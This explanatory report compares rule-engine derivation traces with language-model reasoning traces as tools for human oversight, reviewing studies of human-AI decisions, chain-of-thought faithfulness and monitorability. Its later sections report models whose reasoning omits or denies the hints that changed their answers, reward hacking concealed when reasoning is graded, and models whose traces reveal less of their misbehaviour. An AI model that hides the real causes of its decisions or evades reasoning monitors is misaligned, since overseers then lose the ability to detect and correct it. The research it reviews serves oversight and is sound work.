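| Decision | What the reader has to check | Closest maze task |
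|---|---|---|
| Pay under one of 400 rules, with each fact linked to a page in the file | A few rules and pages | Large maze with a highlighted path |
| Pay under three short rules | Almost the same facts as without a trace | Small maze with a highlighted path |
| Refuse because no rule allows payment | Every possible route to payment | Showing that no exit is reachable |
| Prescribe the best of several drugs | The case for each alternative as well | Finding the nearest of several exits |
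| Refuse credit after a long calculation | Dozens of small steps | Large maze with written directions |

The five-line carer trace belongs in the second row. It is easy to read, but so are the three rules, so a clerk who already has the file would gain little from it. A trace is more useful in the first row, where the program has searched hundreds of rules for one that applies. Even there, the links matter as much as the derivation because they make facts easier to check. The links don't help when a rule is missing, because there is no page to link to.

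The third and fourth rows concern decisions that a single chain of rules can't establish. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. A path to one exit proves that someone can reach it but not that it is the nearest, so they expect an explanation to help only if it includes the shortest path to each exit. Likewise, a doctor could verify that penicillin was the best choice only if the trace also covered the other drugs. A refusal is much easier to check when a rule expressly bars the claimant than when it rests on the absence of any rule in the claimant's favour.

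Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) provide evidence for the last row in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand, or to say how it would change if an input changed. People became less accurate as the number of operations increased, even though researchers generally regarded the models as interpretable. A long derivation can be faithful and use only simple steps, yet give the reader many chances to make a mistake.

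### What the averages show

The maze result is an exception in a large body of research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison.

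The average that Vaccaro and colleagues report is good evidence that adding an explanation doesn't reliably improve performance, but weaker evidence that explanations have no effect. In Bansal's experiments, explanations improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so an analysis of overall performance would show no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues also had too few studies to test whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than others, so their average can't show how an easily checked derivation would perform.

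What did matter was who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
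| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an office would do better to give traces to people who can decide claims well without help than to expect the traces to make up for a lack of knowledge.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer synthesis, reached a similar overall result with almost entirely different studies. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

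In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, apparently reversing the 2024 finding. These gains may not reflect better oversight. The AI was usually more accurate than the people in decision tasks, so they could have gained just by accepting its answers more often, as with trace A. The comparison is also exploratory, since the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The analysis excluded rule-based aids, so it has little direct bearing on derivation traces.

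### Would a clerk do better than these participants?

Most participants in the experiments on insulin, flats, reviews and mazes were members of the public with no special training. This hardly matters for the mazes, because anyone can recognise a wall. It matters much more when the error is an outdated threshold, which an experienced clerk might spot at once but a crowd worker has no way of knowing about. These experiments could therefore underestimate how much a derivation trace would help a specialist.

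Expertise isn't a complete answer, though. Almost everyone knows that a one-bedroom flat rarely needs three bathrooms, yet the people who saw the formula still underused that knowledge. The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did. The one study of clinicians on Fok and Weld's list was about treating sepsis. Its explanations didn't allow verification, and clinicians and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone.

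The sessions were also short. Bansal's participants spent about 13 minutes on the reviews and 16 on the logic questions. Over several months, a clerk might learn which kinds of claim the program gets wrong, or might stop reading traces that have nearly always been fine, but neither could happen in a quarter of an hour. Unlike a clerk, who may never find out about a wrongly paid claim, Bansal's participants were told after every question whether they had been right, which should have helped them learn when to distrust the AI.

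Low stakes are a fair objection, since the maze study with bonuses suggests that people check more when a correct answer is worth more to them. However, the person checking must be the one with something at stake. A wrong refusal may be a disaster for a carer but have no consequences for the clerk, whereas working slowly counts against the clerk's targets. Vasconcelos and colleagues also caution that people may treat serious losses differently from small bonuses, so their results might not extend to medicine or criminal justice.

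The artificial error rates are a more serious limitation. The programs were wrong in 16% to 35% of cases in the insulin, review, logic and maze experiments, because researchers need enough mistakes to measure. Many working systems would be useless at those rates. Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to check a trace and always notices an error. If 20% of decisions are wrong, the clerk finds an error every 15 minutes on average. If 1% are wrong, finding one takes five hours. If the cost-benefit account is right, people should check less as errors become rarer, so they could accept a larger share of the wrong decisions in an office than in the laboratory.

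Real errors may be easier to deal with than the simulated AI's mistakes in the mazes, because one faulty rule can cause many of them. The maze mistakes were unrelated to one another, so finding one didn't help people find the next. An outdated threshold in a rule engine affects every claim that falls between the old figure and the new one. A clerk who notices it once, and can get the rule changed, prevents all the later errors without having to check each claim.

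## Does a language model's written reasoning show what caused its answer?

A clerk can get an outdated threshold changed because the derivation trace identifies the rule that the rule engine applied. If the office replaced the engine with a language model, the clerk would still get an explanation of each decision, probably a more readable one. But the model would have no explicit rule for the clerk to look up, and its explanation might leave out what caused the decision.

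### How a model produces a reasoning trace

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace this way, and then its answer.

A language model's written reasoning can influence its answer because each token depends on the text before it. A model that has written down an intermediate result can use it later. But the answer also depends directly on the question and on the calculation behind each token, which does not appear in the text. For example, a model processing a carer's claim could become likely to refuse it because of the claimant's postcode, but write four sensible sentences about hours of care before refusing.

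When MYCIN identified an organism, its trace recorded the rules it had run, so the trace showed what produced the answer. A language model keeps no such record. Developers train it to predict human writing and then, usually, reward it for good answers. This training favours reasoning that resembles a person's or leads to the right answer, but nothing in it checks the reasoning against the calculation that produced the answer.

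Many users don't see the trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic can return the full reasoning, a summary written by a model, or nothing, which is the default for some of its models. A summary can omit a cause that appears in the trace. Researchers mostly test full traces, so someone reading a summary may learn less than the results below suggest.

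### The hint test

Researchers can't look up the real cause of a language model's answer, so they plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models that anyone can download:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
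3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The hint is the only difference between the two questions, so it probably caused the change. If the trace presents the new answer as the result of ordinary reasoning about chemistry, it has left out the cause. These are Young's totals for the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text:

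```
Runs with a hint            498 questions × 12 models × 5 hints = 29,880
Answer moved to the hint    10,276
Trace acknowledged it        7,161
Trace did not                3,115

Faithfulness rate = 7,161 / 10,276 = 70%
```

The rate excludes the other 19,604 runs because the hint didn't change the answer, so there was no effect for the trace to mention. It therefore differs from the share of all runs in which a hint misled the model and the trace didn't mention it, which was about 10% (3,115 of 29,880).

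The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young used an AI judge to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for key phrases first and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges, which gave a rate of 83%. For the professor hint, the first method gave 54% and the second gave 97%. If a trace mentions the professor but then argues for the professor's answer on other grounds, the phrase search would count it as faithful, while the judge might not. The mention would probably help a human overseer either way, since it shows where to look.

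### What the tests have found since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to the prompt, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. Young recounts that the models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it. This ruled out a simple chain in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer.

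Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the model's written reasoning instead of the question. In one example, 30% of a fictional people own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to work out what share of the whole population owns at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. The researchers then replaced 24% with 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The change to its written reasoning clearly affected its answer in this case.

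The researchers also cut traces short and asked for an immediate answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions. The model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so it rarely needed the steps. A trace like that could still describe good reasons for the answer, but deleting it would seldom have changed the answer. Larger models relied less on their traces on most tasks, perhaps because they could do more of the work without them.

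Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models in 2025. By Young's account, the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time. The table compares Chen's results with some of Young's:

| Model | Tested by | Influential hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
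| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 85% |
| QwQ-32B | Young | 56% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 40% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 are very different. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment account for the gap. A buyer therefore can't reliably treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model, whereas a rule engine's trace is faithful by design. The rankings within one study are more informative, and model size explained very little of the difference between models there.

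How often the models Young tested acknowledged an influential hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79% of those presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. This is a problem for an office that reviews past decisions, because a note in the file that somebody refused the claim last year looks like ordinary background but resembles the kind of hint the models acknowledged least often.

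Hints are also much less likely to appear in the answer than in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyzed 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the response mentioned the hint only in the reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't mention the hint at all. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of the evidence that a hint influenced it, which is a good reason for offices to ask for the full trace.

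### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

The hint test might exaggerate the problem because it uses an unusual prompt, an exam question with a professor's opinion pasted in. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in response to plain questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second question reversed the first, so a consistent model would answer yes to one and no to the other.

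One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

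Either trace might convince someone who saw it alone. The standard for "south of" changed with the order of the places, but neither trace shows this, so a reader can find the problem only by comparing the two. A clerk who reads one decision at a time would never see the other trace.

To avoid counting random slips, Arcuschin and colleagues classed a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed greatly between the two, the model leaned towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and that lean was towards the wrong answer. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

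Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on Chen's test and almost perfectly on this one. The results are compatible because the two percentages have different denominators. Chen counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the many in which no bias affected the answers. Their method also detects only a bias towards answering yes or no, so it would miss a model that consistently favoured certain postcodes.

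The evidence about causes is less certain here than with a planted hint, because changing the order of a question might change which facts the model retrieves. The written reasoning could then accurately show how the model used those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because they could detect some of the model's lean toward one answer in its internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

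### Faithful, complete and useful for monitoring

Researchers often call a trace unfaithful when it doesn't mention a hint, but leaving out a cause is different from stating a false one. So a trace can be faithful but incomplete, meaning that it omits an important cause. A trace is useful for monitoring if a person or program reading it can tell that something is wrong.

Suppose a language model refuses a carer partly because the file records only 34 hours of care and partly because of the postcode, and would have paid if either had been different. It might write any of these:

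| Reasoning trace | Faithful? | Complete? | Would it alert a reader to the postcode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "34 hours is too few, and this postcode has a lot of fraud." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "34 hours is too few." | Yes | No | No |
| "This postcode has a lot of fraud, but I will ignore that. 34 hours is too few." | No | No | Yes |

The last trace contains a false statement but would help an overseer more than the second, which contains none. Most failures in the hint test resemble the second trace, but some include false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' reasoning denied that the question contained any hint, although the hint had influenced the answer.

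In ordinary use, too, a model's written reasoning sometimes omits what caused its answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changed details of prompts to see which ones altered a model's behaviour. It found cases in which the reasoning gave no false cause, but a reader could not have used that reasoning to predict what the model would do.

### The case for reading traces anyway

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that researchers judge reasoning traces by too strict a standard. It treats the trace as a tool the model uses to work something out, not as the model's account of itself. A model doesn't need to write about a hint it can understand immediately, but if the hint takes several steps to decipher, the model needs the trace to work through them, so the steps should appear there.

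METR first found a flaw in Anthropic's original hint test, in which the hint gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong. Models can change their answers by chance. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same questions twice with no hint, the model correctly answered 16 of the 52 it had got wrong the first time. Attributing such changes to the hint means wrongly classifying some faithful traces as unfaithful. Young's hints pointed to a wrong option chosen at random, so a model is less likely to switch to the hinted option by chance, though it still can.

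METR therefore used difficult maths problems without multiple-choice options and kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It wrote 131 clues, some of which gave the answer directly, while others required a calculation or the solution to a puzzle. One clue used an email containing a brainteaser and a note that adding 4 to its solution would give the answer to the maths problem.

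Among 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written steps, METR found only three where the trace may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Chen's. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, then adds 7, METR counts the trace as faithful in the relaxed sense because the steps are visible. That seems the right standard for catching a model that uses a forbidden clue, since no reader would believe the claim about the dream.

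METR also had another model read the traces without seeing the clues and judge whether each run had used one. This detector flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with easy clues, which the traces often didn't acknowledge. This is strong evidence that an incomplete trace can still reveal a lot.

How much work the detector would save depends on how common the problem is. Suppose one run in 100 uses a forbidden clue:

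```
10,000 runs      100 use a clue       9,900 do not
Flagged          99                   376
Correct flags    99 / (99 + 376) = 21%
```

A person would have to review 475 flagged runs to find the 99, far fewer than all 10,000. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in four out of five flagged runs may start dismissing the flags without careful review, as the prescribers did with drug alerts.

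METR acknowledges that its experiment was artificial. The prompts strongly encouraged the models to use the clues, which may have made them easier to spot, and the runs with and without clues started from different prompts. METR also expects traces to be much less reliable for simple behaviour, such as a model taking a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV. Refusing a carer because of a postcode is the same kind of decision and takes no planning or calculation, so METR's best result offers little reassurance about it.

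People who reach opposite conclusions about reasoning traces are often thinking of different uses. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating a trace as an explanation of how the model works. It estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning treat traces this way, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug needs a trace that includes the real reasons, while a developer watching for sabotage needs only enough evidence to raise an alarm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) discuss this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They call it imperfect but promising, warn that it may be fragile, and recommend investing in it alongside other safety methods.

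### Traces became less informative in 2026

By December 2026 there was good evidence that this warning was justified. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A reasoning trace is part of that evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

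One of these properties is the model's need to write down its steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. METR's argument applies only to tasks that a model can't do without the trace, so it covers fewer tasks as this limit rises. METR's 2025 figures are therefore good evidence about the models it tested, but may be too optimistic about current ones.

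The cause seems to be ordinary progress. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two things that should make a trace less informative. The first is how well a model can reason without writing. This improved with some changes to the model's design and with lower perplexity, which means the model predicted text better. Developers are unlikely to stop lowering perplexity, because doing so makes models more capable in general.

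The second measure is how well a model can control what its reasoning contains when instructed to. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and called it good news for monitoring. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. They describe the two measures as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, because a model that could leave something out of its trace may still include it. But OpenAI reported a more direct result in its description of Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*: when Astra misbehaved, its reasoning contained less evidence of the misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

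Developers can also damage traces by rewarding or penalising what they contain. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety document for one of Google's Gemini 4 models, which describes a small training run in which Google tested this. The test looked at reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. When the scoring system had access to the reasoning, the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking became more common. In a comparable run where the scoring system didn't have access to the reasoning, the traces mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

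Rewarding a model for explanations that reviewers like may teach it to write more acceptable reasons without changing its decisions. OpenAI tries not to score reasoning during training but has sometimes done so by accident. It found no clear harm from these incidents, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake.

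Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This made traces easier to monitor in three test models whose traces had become less informative, and also in models whose traces nobody had degraded. The result is encouraging, but reasoning that predicts an answer well need not report its cause. For example, the reasoning "34 hours is too few" would perfectly predict the carer's refusal, even if it omitted the postcode's influence on the decision.

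### The comparison with MYCIN

MYCIN's trace faithfully showed what caused its answer but contained little justification. For the tetracycline rule, it contained only the prohibition. A language model's trace usually contains plenty of justification, and can include the causal chain behind that rule and when a doctor might reasonably break it, but it may not faithfully show what caused the model's answer.

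The model's written reasoning against tetracycline would be just as true if the model had rejected the drug for another reason, such as a note in the file that another doctor had avoided it. A physician deciding about one child could still use the reasoning, because the physician can check the pharmacology in a textbook. Fok and Weld prefer explanations that people can verify for this reason. Their argument is weaker for someone deciding whether to keep using the model, because a model that relied on such a note could follow a mistaken one in the next child's file.

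The two kinds of trace also allow different repairs. An expert who found a bad rule in MYCIN's trace could rewrite the rule, and the program would apply the new version to every later patient. Editing a sentence in a language model's trace may change that one answer, as it did in the television example, but it doesn't change the model. On the next claim, the model may make the same mistake and give a different argument for it, as in the two answers about the salt flat.

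An auditor can find out whether a rule engine uses the claimant's postcode by searching its rules and the data they draw on. With a language model, the auditor would have to rerun the same claims with only the postcodes changed, as in the hint test, repeating each run several times to allow for chance, and compare the decisions.

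## Experiments with people reading language models' reasoning

A clerk usually sees one claim, one answer and the model's written reasoning, whereas an auditor can rerun the model on altered claims. In several experiments published since 2025, researchers put people in the clerk's position. They show participants a model's answers, some right and some wrong, with or without written reasoning, and record which ones participants accept. These experiments measure how people judge the answers, but don't check whether the reasoning is faithful to how the model reached them.

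### Eight exam problems, half of them answered wrongly

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates online. Each person saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The researchers wanted readers who could follow an argument about the problems but couldn't solve them. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, on top of a fixed $3.

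The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, though the published percentages imply 24 in two of them. The groups saw:

- only R1's answer
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, which is closer to what users of most commercial models see
- the answer and a supporting explanation, in which a different model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct
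- the answer and V3's arguments both for and against it

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, in points | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 57.5% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 60.4% |

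In the table, people who saw a full trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers (another table in the paper gives 76% against 61%), but their acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed. Discrimination more than tripled, and it was as high as with arguments for and against. For full traces, these results don't fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept more answers whether or not they are correct. If the traces had only been persuasive, people would have accepted more right and more wrong answers, as they did with trace A in the carer example.

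The paper also states that traces significantly increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its own figures, false trust was 41.9% with a full trace and 47.3% with only the answer, the highest of the five groups. The conclusion fits supporting explanations a little better. With them, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 4 points, though acceptance of right answers rose by almost 14.

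The traces did not help people stop more errors, however. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and its clerks accept right and wrong ones at the rates in the table:

```
                            Answer only    Full trace
Right decisions accepted    574 of 950     713 of 950
Wrong decisions stopped      23 of 50       23 of 50
```

Clerks with traces would send back far fewer good decisions, which is a real benefit, but just as many bad ones would get through.

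The significance tests don't show whether traces help, because none of them compares people who saw a full trace with people who saw only the answer. Each test compares one of the other groups with people who saw arguments for and against. The for-and-against group made significantly more correct judgments than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw a supporting explanation (p = 0.017). It did not differ significantly from people who saw a full trace in correct judgments (p = 0.93) or in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14).

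A rough test of the missing comparison, 75 of 100 right answers accepted against 58 of 96, gives a p-value of about 0.03. The test treats the answers as independent, but each person contributed four, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that full traces help people recognise right answers, and it gives little reason to think full traces make people accept more wrong ones.

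The best support for the researchers' warning comes from a question they asked after each judgment, which was whether the reasoning had helped the person understand how the model reached its answer. These counts for the full-trace group follow from the published percentages:

| Reader's rating of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
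| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people rated a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When they rated it unhelpful, they rejected most of the wrong answers but also almost half of the right ones. Because people gave the rating after judging the answer, some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. But the pattern also fits people judging an argument sound because they feel they can follow it.

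How helpful people found a text was a poor guide to where it came from. They rated the full trace helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, the lowest figure for any format. The supporting explanation had the highest, 83%, even though V3 wrote it from the question and the answer without seeing R1's reasoning.

### Arguments for and against

For the last group, the researchers told V3 to write up to 250 words on why an answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. One problem was to evaluate an integral, and R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. V3's case for this answer set out the calculation. Its case against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate result, which would lead to another option, π²/4 + 2. R1 had not made any of these mistakes, but a reader had to check the calculation to know that.

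If Koehler is right that explaining a conclusion raises confidence because people stop considering the alternatives, then showing people a case against the answer should counteract the effect. The results fit this prediction. Sensitivity (d'), which measures how well people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.57 with a full trace and 0.54 with arguments for and against. The criterion (c) was −0.18 with the answer alone and −0.39 with a trace, meaning that people required less evidence to accept an answer when they saw a trace. With the two-sided arguments, it was −0.19.

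Whether traces or arguments for and against are better depends on how often the answers are wrong and how much harm accepting a wrong one does. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, readers of traces would accept about seven more of each than readers of arguments for and against. At that error rate, the arguments are preferable if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good. But if only 5% of answers are wrong, readers of traces would accept about 69 more right answers per 1,000 and about four more wrong ones.

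The format probably works better when the objections are specific. An objection such as "The figure of 1,380 may leave out a partner's pay" would direct the clerk to the payslips. "Someone may have misapplied the income rule" could appear under every claim, and clerks who read objections like that all day would soon ignore them. Bansal and colleagues' disappointing results with arguments for the AI's second choice are another reason for caution.

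### The formats people preferred

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked people to decide whether an answer was right, as Palod's participants did, and also to find the faulty step. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, and presented each solution in six formats, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a general template applied to the problem.

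The researchers then inserted one error into some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem. Readers selected the step they thought was wrong, or answered that there was no error or that they couldn't tell. At the end of the session, they chose the format they found most helpful.

| Format | Votes for most helpful (of 50) | Noticed the error | Picked the right step | False alarms on correct solutions |
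|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Subproblems | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| General template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |

The fourth column counts only readers who named a particular step. Five people chose none of the formats.

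Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but detect and locate errors better in plain steps. Their figures support the claim about locating errors but not the one about detecting them. Readers noticed between 92% and 96% of the errors in every format, and plain steps had the lowest rate, though only by one or two readers. With plain steps, one of 22 readers picked the wrong step as the error, compared with nine of 21 with plans. The researchers report no significance tests, but this gap is too large to dismiss easily, and both formats contained errors in the same kinds of problem. Errors in plans may be harder to locate because they reappear when the model carries the plan out, so several steps look wrong.

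The evidence that what people like differs from what helps them is fairly convincing for plans, but the difference is unproven for subproblems. Subproblems were as popular as plain steps, and readers located errors in them almost as well. Lim and colleagues object that subproblems produced the most false alarms, but only five readers raised one, compared with two for plain steps.

A clerk who notices that something is wrong can stop a decision, but has to locate the error to get a faulty rule changed. A derivation trace looks most like the plain steps, which is mildly encouraging. But readers in this experiment could check each premise against the whole problem on the screen, while a clerk has to look in the file.

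Readers agreed much less about which steps mattered. Lim and colleagues asked them to identify the step that led most directly to the answer, and a step that introduced an important supporting fact. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 on the first question, depending on the format, and from 0.05 to 0.48 on the second. These scores don't measure whether readers were correct, and a solution may have several equally important steps. Still, if an office told its clerks to check only the key step of each trace, two clerks might check different steps.

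### How well people think they did

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge their own performance more accurately, since people who know their judgment is poor can ask for help. The 559 participants answered ten logic questions modelled on the law school entrance test. They had to send the AI at least one message about each question and could send as many more as they liked. One group got only answers, one got answers with a summary of the reasoning, and one got the full reasoning trace followed by a button that revealed the answer.

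| Average per person | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they had answered correctly | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

All three groups overestimated their scores, guessing about eight on average. The full-trace group overestimated the most because it scored lower than the other groups but guessed about the same. Within each group, people's estimates had almost no correlation with their real scores.

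The traces may not have caused the lower scores. Users can't see GPT-5's full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, for the full-trace group. They chose questions on which each model scored five out of ten, but the smaller model's reasoning may still have been harder to follow, and only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. About a third of that group described accepting the model's answers with little checking. Another tenth found the traces a burden, including one person who asked the model to "dumb it down".

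The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries raised trust but did not change scores. People may have ignored the summaries, or they may have accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, with the two effects cancelling out as in Bansal's experiments. When an AI is wrong half the time, accepting more of its answers indiscriminately neither raises nor lowers the score. Fernandes and colleagues don't report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, so we can't tell which explanation is correct.

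### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

In the carer example, the clerk might know from a phone call that the claimant's partner has a job, although the file doesn't mention it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied a similar situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They had 752 people act as hiring managers and decide on 40 candidates with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20, both the person and the AI knew the candidate's scores for education and experience. For the other 20, the person also knew a score for personality fit, which mattered more to the right decision than either of the other scores. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this score.

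Participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. Some saw no reasoning, some saw one paragraph, and some saw three.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing the fit score, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

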